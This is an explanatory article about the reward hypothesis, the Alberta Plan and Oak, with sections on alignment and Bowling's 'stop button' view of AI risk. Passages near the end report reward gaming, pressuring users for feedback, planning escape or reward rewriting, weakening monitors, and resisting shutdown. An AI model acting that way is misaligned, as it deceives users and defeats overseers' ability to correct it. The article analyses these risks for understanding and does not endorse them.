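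Adding the two rewards with a weight w on r₂ doesn't help. RL is then worth 1 − w and RR is worth w. If w is below one half, the agent breaks the limit every time. If w is above one half, it always chooses RR and earns no r₁. At one half the two are tied, so the agent has no reason to prefer the even mixture, which is the best it can do within the limit.

Bowling and colleagues argue in an appendix that these goals have an unattractive property, and they don't try to accommodate them. Suppose a coin toss gives RR on heads and a choice between the original A and B on tails. Before the toss, the better plan is to choose B on tails. But once tails has come up, RR is no longer possible, B breaks the limit, and A is better. The right choice after tails depends on what would have happened after heads. Bowling and colleagues find this much harder to accept than giving up independence in the abstract.

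This is a good argument against limits on averages over things that might have happened. It is weaker against a regulator's cap on the crash rate of a whole fleet, because the other taxis' trips really take place. But a goal defined over the fleet's entire history could take those trips into account. The designer could also attach a large finite penalty to every history that exceeds the limit. This would satisfy the four classical axioms, but a large enough benefit could then justify exceeding the limit.

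### Risk

Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 on a coin toss and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Its goal is a high average total with little variation, which it scores as the mean minus c times the variance. If it always takes 1, the total is 1 or 2, and the score is 1.5 − 0.25c. If it always chooses the opposite of the toss, the total is always 1, and so is the score. When c is above 2, the second policy is best. But the agent has to remember the toss to follow that policy, and maximizing a Markov reward never requires such memory.

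Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose the same repair as before, adding the first reward to the state. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, instead say that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals. They are right about the variance penalty. A guaranteed total of 2 scores 2, which is better than a guaranteed total of 1, which scores 1. If each is mixed half-and-half with a guaranteed 1, the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores less than 1 when c is above 2, while the second remains a guaranteed 1. The order reverses, which violates independence, and adding a record of the past to the state does not prevent this.

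With memory, a reward can make the opposite choice best in this one environment, but only by ranking a total of 1 above a total of 2. In an environment where the first reward is always 1, the agent would then turn down an extra point that it should take under the original goal.

Ordinary caution about money is easier to handle. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than an even chance of $2 million. This preference fits the four classical axioms, because the second million may add less utility than the first. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward with a fixed discount of at least 0.5 can express the standard utility functions for this kind of caution. For example, if utility is the square root of the total, the first unit adds 1 and the second only about 0.41, so the reward for a unit depends on how much the agent already has. In this case, keeping a record of the running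 total solves the problem.

### Is one number enough?

In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximizing a reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its abilities. They imagined an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects. In a rich enough world, it might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and build a company. They also said that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that intelligence needs several rewards kept separate.

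Part of their case is the mathematical point that weights can't express a strict order of priority, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties. Skalse and Abate later proved more generally that a ranking of policies built from several expected rewards is equivalent to a single Markov reward only if it amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. This excludes strict priorities, as well as judging a policy by its worst objective or by how many targets it meets, except in degenerate cases. Bowling and colleagues accept that several rewards can express goals that a single reward can't, but point out that these goals always break at least one axiom.

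The disagreement is then over whether the axioms are worth keeping. Giving safety strict priority over speed breaks continuity, because no gain in speed can make up for even the smallest loss of safety. A taxi that followed this rule would never drive, since driving always carries some risk. People who say "safety first" presumably mean something weaker, and a large weight on safety may express it well enough. Independence is harder to defend this way, because people who set limits on averages often mean them literally.

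In the rest of their reply to Silver and his co-authors, Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals have no single reward, because the value of food relative to water changes with hunger and thirst. They also argue that an agent that tracks its objectives separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change. Bowling's paper addresses neither point. It examines Sutton's 2004 claim that a reward can express any goal, and does not cover whether maximizing reward produces intelligence, how brains work, or whether a single number is the best signal to learn from. It comes closest to these questions in a footnote, which raises the possibility that any system able to achieve every goal would have to maximize reward at least implicitly.

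Values that cannot be compared are a problem for completeness, the first axiom. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel, who also co-wrote the reward paper, and his colleagues ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They recommend learning what the five axioms exclude and staying open to other ways of describing goals, but they do not conclude that researchers should abandon reward.

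One alternative is to let people answer "incomparable" when shown two examples of behavior, as Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) do in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. Existing methods commonly discard such cases, but this one treats the answer as evidence that two objectives conflict, and infers a separate reward for each objective. The model is harder to fit, and the designer must know in advance how many objectives there are. The result is usually a set of policies, none of which beats another on every objective, so somebody still has to choose one.

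Whether the reward hypothesis holds also depends on Bowling and colleagues' definitions, which Abel and Ho treat as one choice among several. Abel and Ho's 2026 paper lists eleven formal languages for goals, including constraints, strict priorities, "good enough" thresholds and temporal logic, which can state what must happen and in what order. They count average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, but Bowling and colleagues' formula already covers average reward.

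### From a reward that exists to an aligned agent

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The reward paper covers the case where a designer has a goal and a separate agent pursues it, but it does not discuss alignment itself. Its consequences for alignment must therefore be inferred, mostly with the help of other researchers' work.

The most direct consequence for alignment is that a designer who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to fit the five axioms, whether or not it did before. If the goal included an absolute limit, the reward will replace it with a penalty that other rewards can outweigh. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms that designers could use instead to handle constraints, strict priorities and risk.

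Even if a goal satisfies all five axioms, so that a suitable reward exists, people may be unable to state that reward. Vamplew and colleagues make this point about the squirrel, an example from Silver and his co-authors. Describing its behavior as maximizing "survival" doesn't help anyone build a signal that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that a true reward exists, but that the agent works from a stand-in based on what the designer communicates. If the designer's message is k bits long, the stand-in can't contain more than k bits of information about the true reward. They give conditions under which an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes a fixed stand-in does worse than one acting blindly, unless the message is impractically long.

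In their example, an AI system maintains the software of a power grid. If it acts at random, it does little harm, because even getting a change accepted takes skill. The danger comes from competently pursuing the wrong measure, and they show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount can give good results. Their conditions are idealized and assume a fixed reward, whereas developers revise rewards when they see bad behavior. But they never dispute the reward hypothesis, so showing that a perfect reward exists does not answer their argument.

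It is also unclear whose preferences the reward should represent. The axioms apply to one consistent set of preferences, while companies often train AI models on comparisons from many people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes three answers to a prompt. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two-thirds of the time. This can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent, if a third of the people rank the answers 1-2-3, a third 2-3-1 and a third 3-1-2.

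No single score can reproduce these results. In the usual model, the difference between two answers' scores determines how often one beats the other, and winning two-thirds of the time means a difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. Going around the circle, the three differences add up to 3 ln 2. But the differences between three numbers, taken in a circle, always add up to zero:

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + (s₃ − s₁) = 0.

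The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split in every comparison. Modeling the answers in more detail doesn't solve this. Dong and colleagues find that extra detail reduces one kind of error but exposes more circular preferences, so an intermediate level of detail often fits best.

A consistent group goal is still possible. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each member's preferences and the group's preferences follow expected utility theory, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so somebody has to decide how much each person counts.

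Decades of psychology experiments have shown that individual people are not always consistent either. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person's goal is different from how they behave in pursuing it, so irrational behavior doesn't prove that the goal is irrational. This distinction defends the theorem, but it is little help to a developer who has to infer the goal from the behavior.

Finally, an agent trained on a reward may not end up pursuing it. Steven Byrnes (2025) raises this problem in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which criticizes a proposal by Silver and Sutton. Bowling had no part in the proposal. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from measurable signals relevant to the user's goal, and adjust it as the user gives feedback. For a user who wants to get fitter, the signals might be heart rate, sleep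 and steps taken.

Byrnes first objects that a capable agent would exploit any such measure. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or pressure the user into giving good feedback. His second objection is that agents of this kind choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward. The real reward corrects that estimate only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to escape or to rewrite the reward. He compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug because they judge it a bad plan, and so never experience how rewarding it would be.

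Silver has said in an interview that an agent could notice signs of human distress and adapt, though he added that he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes accepts that developers can fix most such problems today by watching what an agent does and changing the reward, but he expects this to stop working once more capable agents can plan around being corrected. If someone could write down the reward that Bowling's theorem guarantees, that would answer Byrnes's objection about the step counter. It wouldn't answer his other objection, because the agent would still choose its plans using an estimate that might be wrong.

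## What does the Alberta Plan propose, and what has Bowling said about AI risk?

A reward defines a goal but does not specify how an agent should learn to reach it. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) describe how they intend to find out over the next five to ten years. They want to understand intelligence and are not concerned with immediate applications. Their proposed agents would run for a long time in a world far more complex than themselves and learn to predict and control what they observe, especially their reward.

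Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022) reports a talk in which Sutton called the plan a retreat because it takes each problem back to the simplest setting in which it arises. The goal is still very ambitious. In the same talk, Sutton estimated about a one in four chance that someone would create an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030. That estimate is Sutton's own and does not appear in the plan.

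### Four commitments

The plan's agents learn only from ordinary experience, meaning their own observations, actions and rewards. Sutton and colleagues give low priority to prepared training sets, human labels and built-in expert knowledge, because methods that rely on them typically don't improve in step with computing power. Developers of language models, by contrast, begin by training on enormous amounts of human writing.

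The plan also treats every time step alike, which Sutton and colleagues call temporal uniformity. The agent has no separate training period, and if it learns or plans at all, it does so at every step. DeepStack would violate this rule, because its neural network had finished learning before it played the professionals. Sutton and colleagues describe the rule as partly a discipline for themselves and accept that they may sometimes have to break it.

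The Alberta Plan's commitment to computing power means that researchers should favor methods such as learning and search, which get better as computers get faster. It also means accounting for limited computation, because an agent always has to trade the quality of a decision against the time it takes. Like a chess player who makes a safe waiting move while still thinking, the agent should be able to act at once while slower planning improves its policy in the background.

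Finally, the environment may contain other agents, which may change their behavior in response to what the agent does. Bowling had studied this problem since his thesis. The other agents may be people. Sutton and colleagues want to build systems that improve a person's perception and decisions, which they call intelligence amplification.

### The base agent and the twelve steps

The plan's starting design, the "base agent", has four parts. Perception condenses the agent's history into a short summary, called its state. For a delivery robot, the state might include its likely position and its remaining battery charge. Reactive policies choose actions from the state. Value functions estimate how much reward will follow. The transition model predicts the next state and reward if the agent takes a given action. To plan, the agent uses this model to predict the results of various actions, evaluates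 those results with its value functions, and adjusts its policies. All four parts can be learned, but Sutton and colleagues say perception is perhaps the least understood.

The twelve steps lead from single abilities to complete agents. Sutton and colleagues don't expect anyone to follow them strictly in order.

| Steps | Aim |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Learn continually from examples with known answers, first with fixed inputs and then with features the learner constructs |
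| 3–4 | Do the same for predictions over time and for choosing actions |
| 5–6 | Extend these methods to average reward and to problems that never restart |
| 7–9 | Plan with a learned model, build a first complete prototype, and control what the agent plans about |
| 10–11 | Add options and models of them, then keep replacing the ones that don't help (Oak) |
| 12 | Show that such an agent can make another agent, possibly a person, more capable |

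Step 1 shows how small the starting problems are. A learner multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and an offset, and compares its prediction with the right answer. It then corrects each weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × error × input.

Usually an expert picks one step size for all the weights. Sutton and colleagues want the learner to find a separate step size for each weight. Suppose a program predicts a building's energy use from the outdoor temperature and a broken sensor. Both inputs are currently 1, and the prediction is 2 too low. If the step sizes are 0.5 for temperature and 0.01 for the sensor, the temperature weight rises by 1 and the sensor weight by 0.02. With 0.5 for both, each weight would rise by 1, and the program would rely on the broken sensor as much as on the temperature.

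Separate step sizes could also help with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton argues that the problem is curable. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would barely change them. The learner also needs a supply of new features, which is the subject of Step 2. Sutton's group has an algorithm for this, continual backprop, which trains a network in the usual way but keeps adding new units with random weights. Sutton calls Step 2 almost the most important step, because an agent that can do it could keep its model of the world up to date.

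### Oak

The later steps deal with a weakness that Bowling had described years earlier. In *The New Intelligence*, a feature from about 2017 in the student newspaper The Gateway, Bowling explains that learning programs do badly at Atari games in which the first points come only after a long series of correct actions. If most mistakes are fatal, the program learns to avoid risks and never develops the skills it needs. Bowling says people do better partly because they bring experience from other games and from life.

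Oak is meant to let an agent build larger units of behavior for itself. Suppose the delivery robot has a feature whose value is high when the robot is at an elevator. The process then works as follows.

- The agent sets itself the subtask of reaching a state where the feature is high, without ignoring the ordinary reward it gains or loses on the way.
- It learns an option that solves the subtask, here a policy for getting to the elevator and a rule to stop on arrival.
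- It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
- It plans with that model, so it can compare "elevator, then mail room" with another route without imagining every turn of its wheels.

Step 10 of the plan introduces this sequence, and Step 11 adds the feedback that makes it Oak. The agent keeps checking whether its features, subtasks, options and models are useful. If the elevator model never helps with planning, the agent eventually deletes it, along with its option and subtask, and tries a different feature. It can also blend several options, like notes in a chord. By Sutton's 2025 lecture, described in NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the sequence explicitly included constructing new features, and every learned weight had its own step size, as in Step 1.

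Much of this is still a proposal. Sutton and colleagues admit that the last steps are the least concrete. In the 2026 interview, Sutton said that no system had yet learned a model and then planned with it. His co-founder Khurram Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the agent has discovered for itself.

### How to judge an agent that never stops learning

Researchers usually train an agent, freeze it, and measure its average total reward over many fresh starts. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) argues that this approach makes no sense for an agent that keeps learning in a world that can't be restarted. Bowling is one of the paper's four authors, and its examples of the approach include two of his projects, DeepStack and the Arcade Learning Environment.

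They don't accept average reward per step as a solution either. If an agent can't return to every part of its world, a high average may only mean that it was lucky where it ended up. This objection poses a difficulty for the Alberta Plan, which uses average reward as the objective in Steps 5 through 8.

Their replacement comes from Bowling's work on games. An equilibrium strategy is safe in two-player poker, but it isn't guaranteed to be safe with three or more players, or when one player's gain isn't another's loss. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020), which Bowling co-wrote, proposed judging a player by looking back at the games it actually played. The test is whether the player would have earned more by making any one of a set of "deviations", which are systematic changes to how it acts. A player is "hindsight rational" if its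 average regret for not making any one of these changes goes to zero.

The choice of deviations matters because, as Morrill and colleagues proved, no kind that is practical to compute covers all the others. They compare the player to a driver who receives route recommendations. In one kind of deviation, the driver ignores the recommendations from a certain part of the city onward, and in another, only at a single intersection. Counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind Bowling's poker programs, guards against a third kind, in which the driver ignores the recommendations until reaching some part of the city and follows them from there.

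In a game, the players can start again. Elelimy and colleagues adapted the idea to a single life without restarts. Their deviation regret is

average over all times t of [V(t, with the change) − V(t)],

where V(t) is the discounted reward the agent can expect from time t onward, given everything that has happened so far. The comparison always starts from the situation the agent is really in.

They illustrate this with a world of two states. Staying put earns 2 per step in the good state and 1 in the other, switching costs 10, and the discount factor is 0.5. Staying forever is therefore worth 4 in the good state and 2 in the other. An agent that has left the good state should not go back, because returning would be worth −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8. Compared with an agent that never left, it will always look worse. But it is now doing the best it can, so its deviation regret is zero from here on. (With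 a discount factor above 11/12, going back would be worthwhile.)

This is a reasonable way to judge learning, but an agent could ruin its prospects with one bad move, and its average regret would still shrink toward zero if it then made the best of what was left. Low regret would therefore be poor evidence that an agent is safe, since safety depends largely on avoiding mistakes that can't be undone. Elelimy and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure can't rank two agents, because each creates its own sequence of situations.

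An agent can estimate its regret from its own experience if it takes every action with at least a small probability. If it chose an action with probability 0.2 and the changed policy would have chosen it with probability 0.6, the estimate gives the result three times the weight. These weights multiply from step to step, so the estimate can become very noisy when the agent looks far ahead.

To test the measure, Elelimy and colleagues took Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, and removed the restarts. They trained ten copies of a standard reinforcement learning agent for 50 million steps each. All ten improved at first, but by 20 million steps all had stopped learning successfully. The researchers then tested policies from earlier saved versions of each agent's network. After the agents failed, the best of these policies almost always did better than the agent, so the networks were capable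 of good behavior that the learning method had lost. The experiment covered only one task and one algorithm, but falling rewards alone would not have shown that a better policy was available.

In the paper, Elelimy and colleagues keep the reward hypothesis. They assume that the agent's goal satisfies all five axioms and change only how they measure the agent's success.

### What became of the plan

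After DeepMind closed its Edmonton office, Sutton set up the nonprofit Openmind Research Institute with two former colleagues from that office, Joseph Modayil and Melanie Marvin. Its purpose was to carry out the Alberta Plan, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023). Academica's *UAlberta professor launches Openmind Research Institute with Huawei funding* reports that the Canadian arm of the Chinese company Huawei gave $4.8 million, and that neither Huawei nor Openmind would claim intellectual property.

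In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current hardware, since the memory alone would probably use more than that. The lab's first research post returned to Step 1 of the plan and extended IDBD to neural networks, according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. IDBD is an older method of Sutton's for setting step sizes, and the plan lists it as a starting point. In the lab's tests, the new version learned the real pattern in the data, while standard training also learned the noise.

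### The case against starting from scratch

The main objection to the plan is that the approach it rejects has worked well. By late 2026, AI systems trained first on human data had solved famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No agent built on the plan has done anything comparable. Reinforcement learning also contributed much to these systems, but their developers apply it after the models have learned from human text. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the plan's starting point than against reinforcement learning.

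Sutton replies that such systems don't keep learning from experience. A language model can take in new information during a conversation, but its weights stay fixed while people use it. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is too big for any agent to learn everything in advance, so an agent has to keep adapting to whichever part it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense that tells them how their body is positioned. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

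Javed accepts that there are exceptions. The coding tool Cursor has updated its autocomplete model using data from its users. But it pools data from many people into one large update, so an individual can't teach the model something specific. Sutton also argues that mathematics and board games are easier than most of life because their rules are known, so the agent doesn't have to learn how its world works.

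That is a fair account of what these systems lack, but it doesn't show that the plan would provide it. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton went further and argued that generative AI can't evaluate its own output and so can't make real discoveries. The mathematical results of the following months are hard to reconcile with that claim, even if proof-checking software did some of the evaluating.

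There seems to be little criticism of the plan itself, as opposed to Sutton's views on language models. One example comes from an episode of the podcast TalkRL, recorded just after Sutton lectured on Oak at a 2025 conference in Edmonton. The researcher Jake Beck found it odd that Sutton warned against building human ideas into AI and then presented an architecture full of them. Beck and another researcher, Alex Goldie, argued that planning and useful abstractions would emerge on their own in a flexible enough system with enough data and tasks. Beck added that language models already learn within a conversation.

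Both nevertheless agreed that agents will need to learn more from experience. The podcast's host, Robin Chauhan, also said that other agents had hardly any role in Oak, although human intelligence may have evolved largely to meet social needs. Considering other agents is one of the plan's four commitments, and much of Bowling's own research is about them, but they hardly appear before the last of the plan's twelve steps.

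### Bowling on AI risk

Bowling's most direct public remarks on AI risk come from an interview for a University of Alberta magazine. In *The Advance of AI*, Grierson (2018) asks how people could keep an AI system from pursuing its own agenda, and Bowling answers, "Stop button." He says nobody would build an escalator or a robot without one. If something unpredictable happened, people would turn the system off, investigate, fix it and put it back to work. Bowling applies this only to systems people might deploy in the near future. He calls anything beyond that speculative, but doesn't think people should stop speculating about it.

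A stop button helps only if people notice the problem in time and the system doesn't interfere, and in 2026 there were reports of AI agents weakening the monitoring meant to catch them. The kind of agent the Alberta Plan describes would make both conditions harder to meet. Because it never stops learning, its behavior could change after its developers had tested it. It might also have a reason to resist being switched off, since an agent that maximizes total reward may expect less reward if that happens. Byrnes's worry about agents that plan around correction applies here too.

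Bowling also told Grierson that there was "quite a bit less" existential fear among machine-learning researchers than among the public. This remark describes the mood in the field in 2018, which may have changed, and isn't an argument that the risk is low. Bowling was more worried about people passing bad habits on to machines without noticing. For example, a system that learns from language can pick up its gender bias, and someone might then use it to process university admissions or mortgage applications.

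The Alberta Plan, which Bowling signed four years later with two co-authors, is optimistic. It says that the consequences of understanding intelligence are difficult to foresee and that every powerful technology can be abused. The three are nevertheless "convinced" that more far-sighted and complex intelligence will "overall be good for the world", though they give no argument for this.

In a 2023 talk reported by Taproot Edmonton, Sutton suggested that fears of human extinction from AI are unfounded and compared future AI agents to children who may teach their parents something fundamental. Signing the Alberta Plan doesn't commit Bowling to either view. Web searches turn up no later interview or talk in which Bowling discusses AI risk, though he may have addressed it elsewhere, such as in an open letter.
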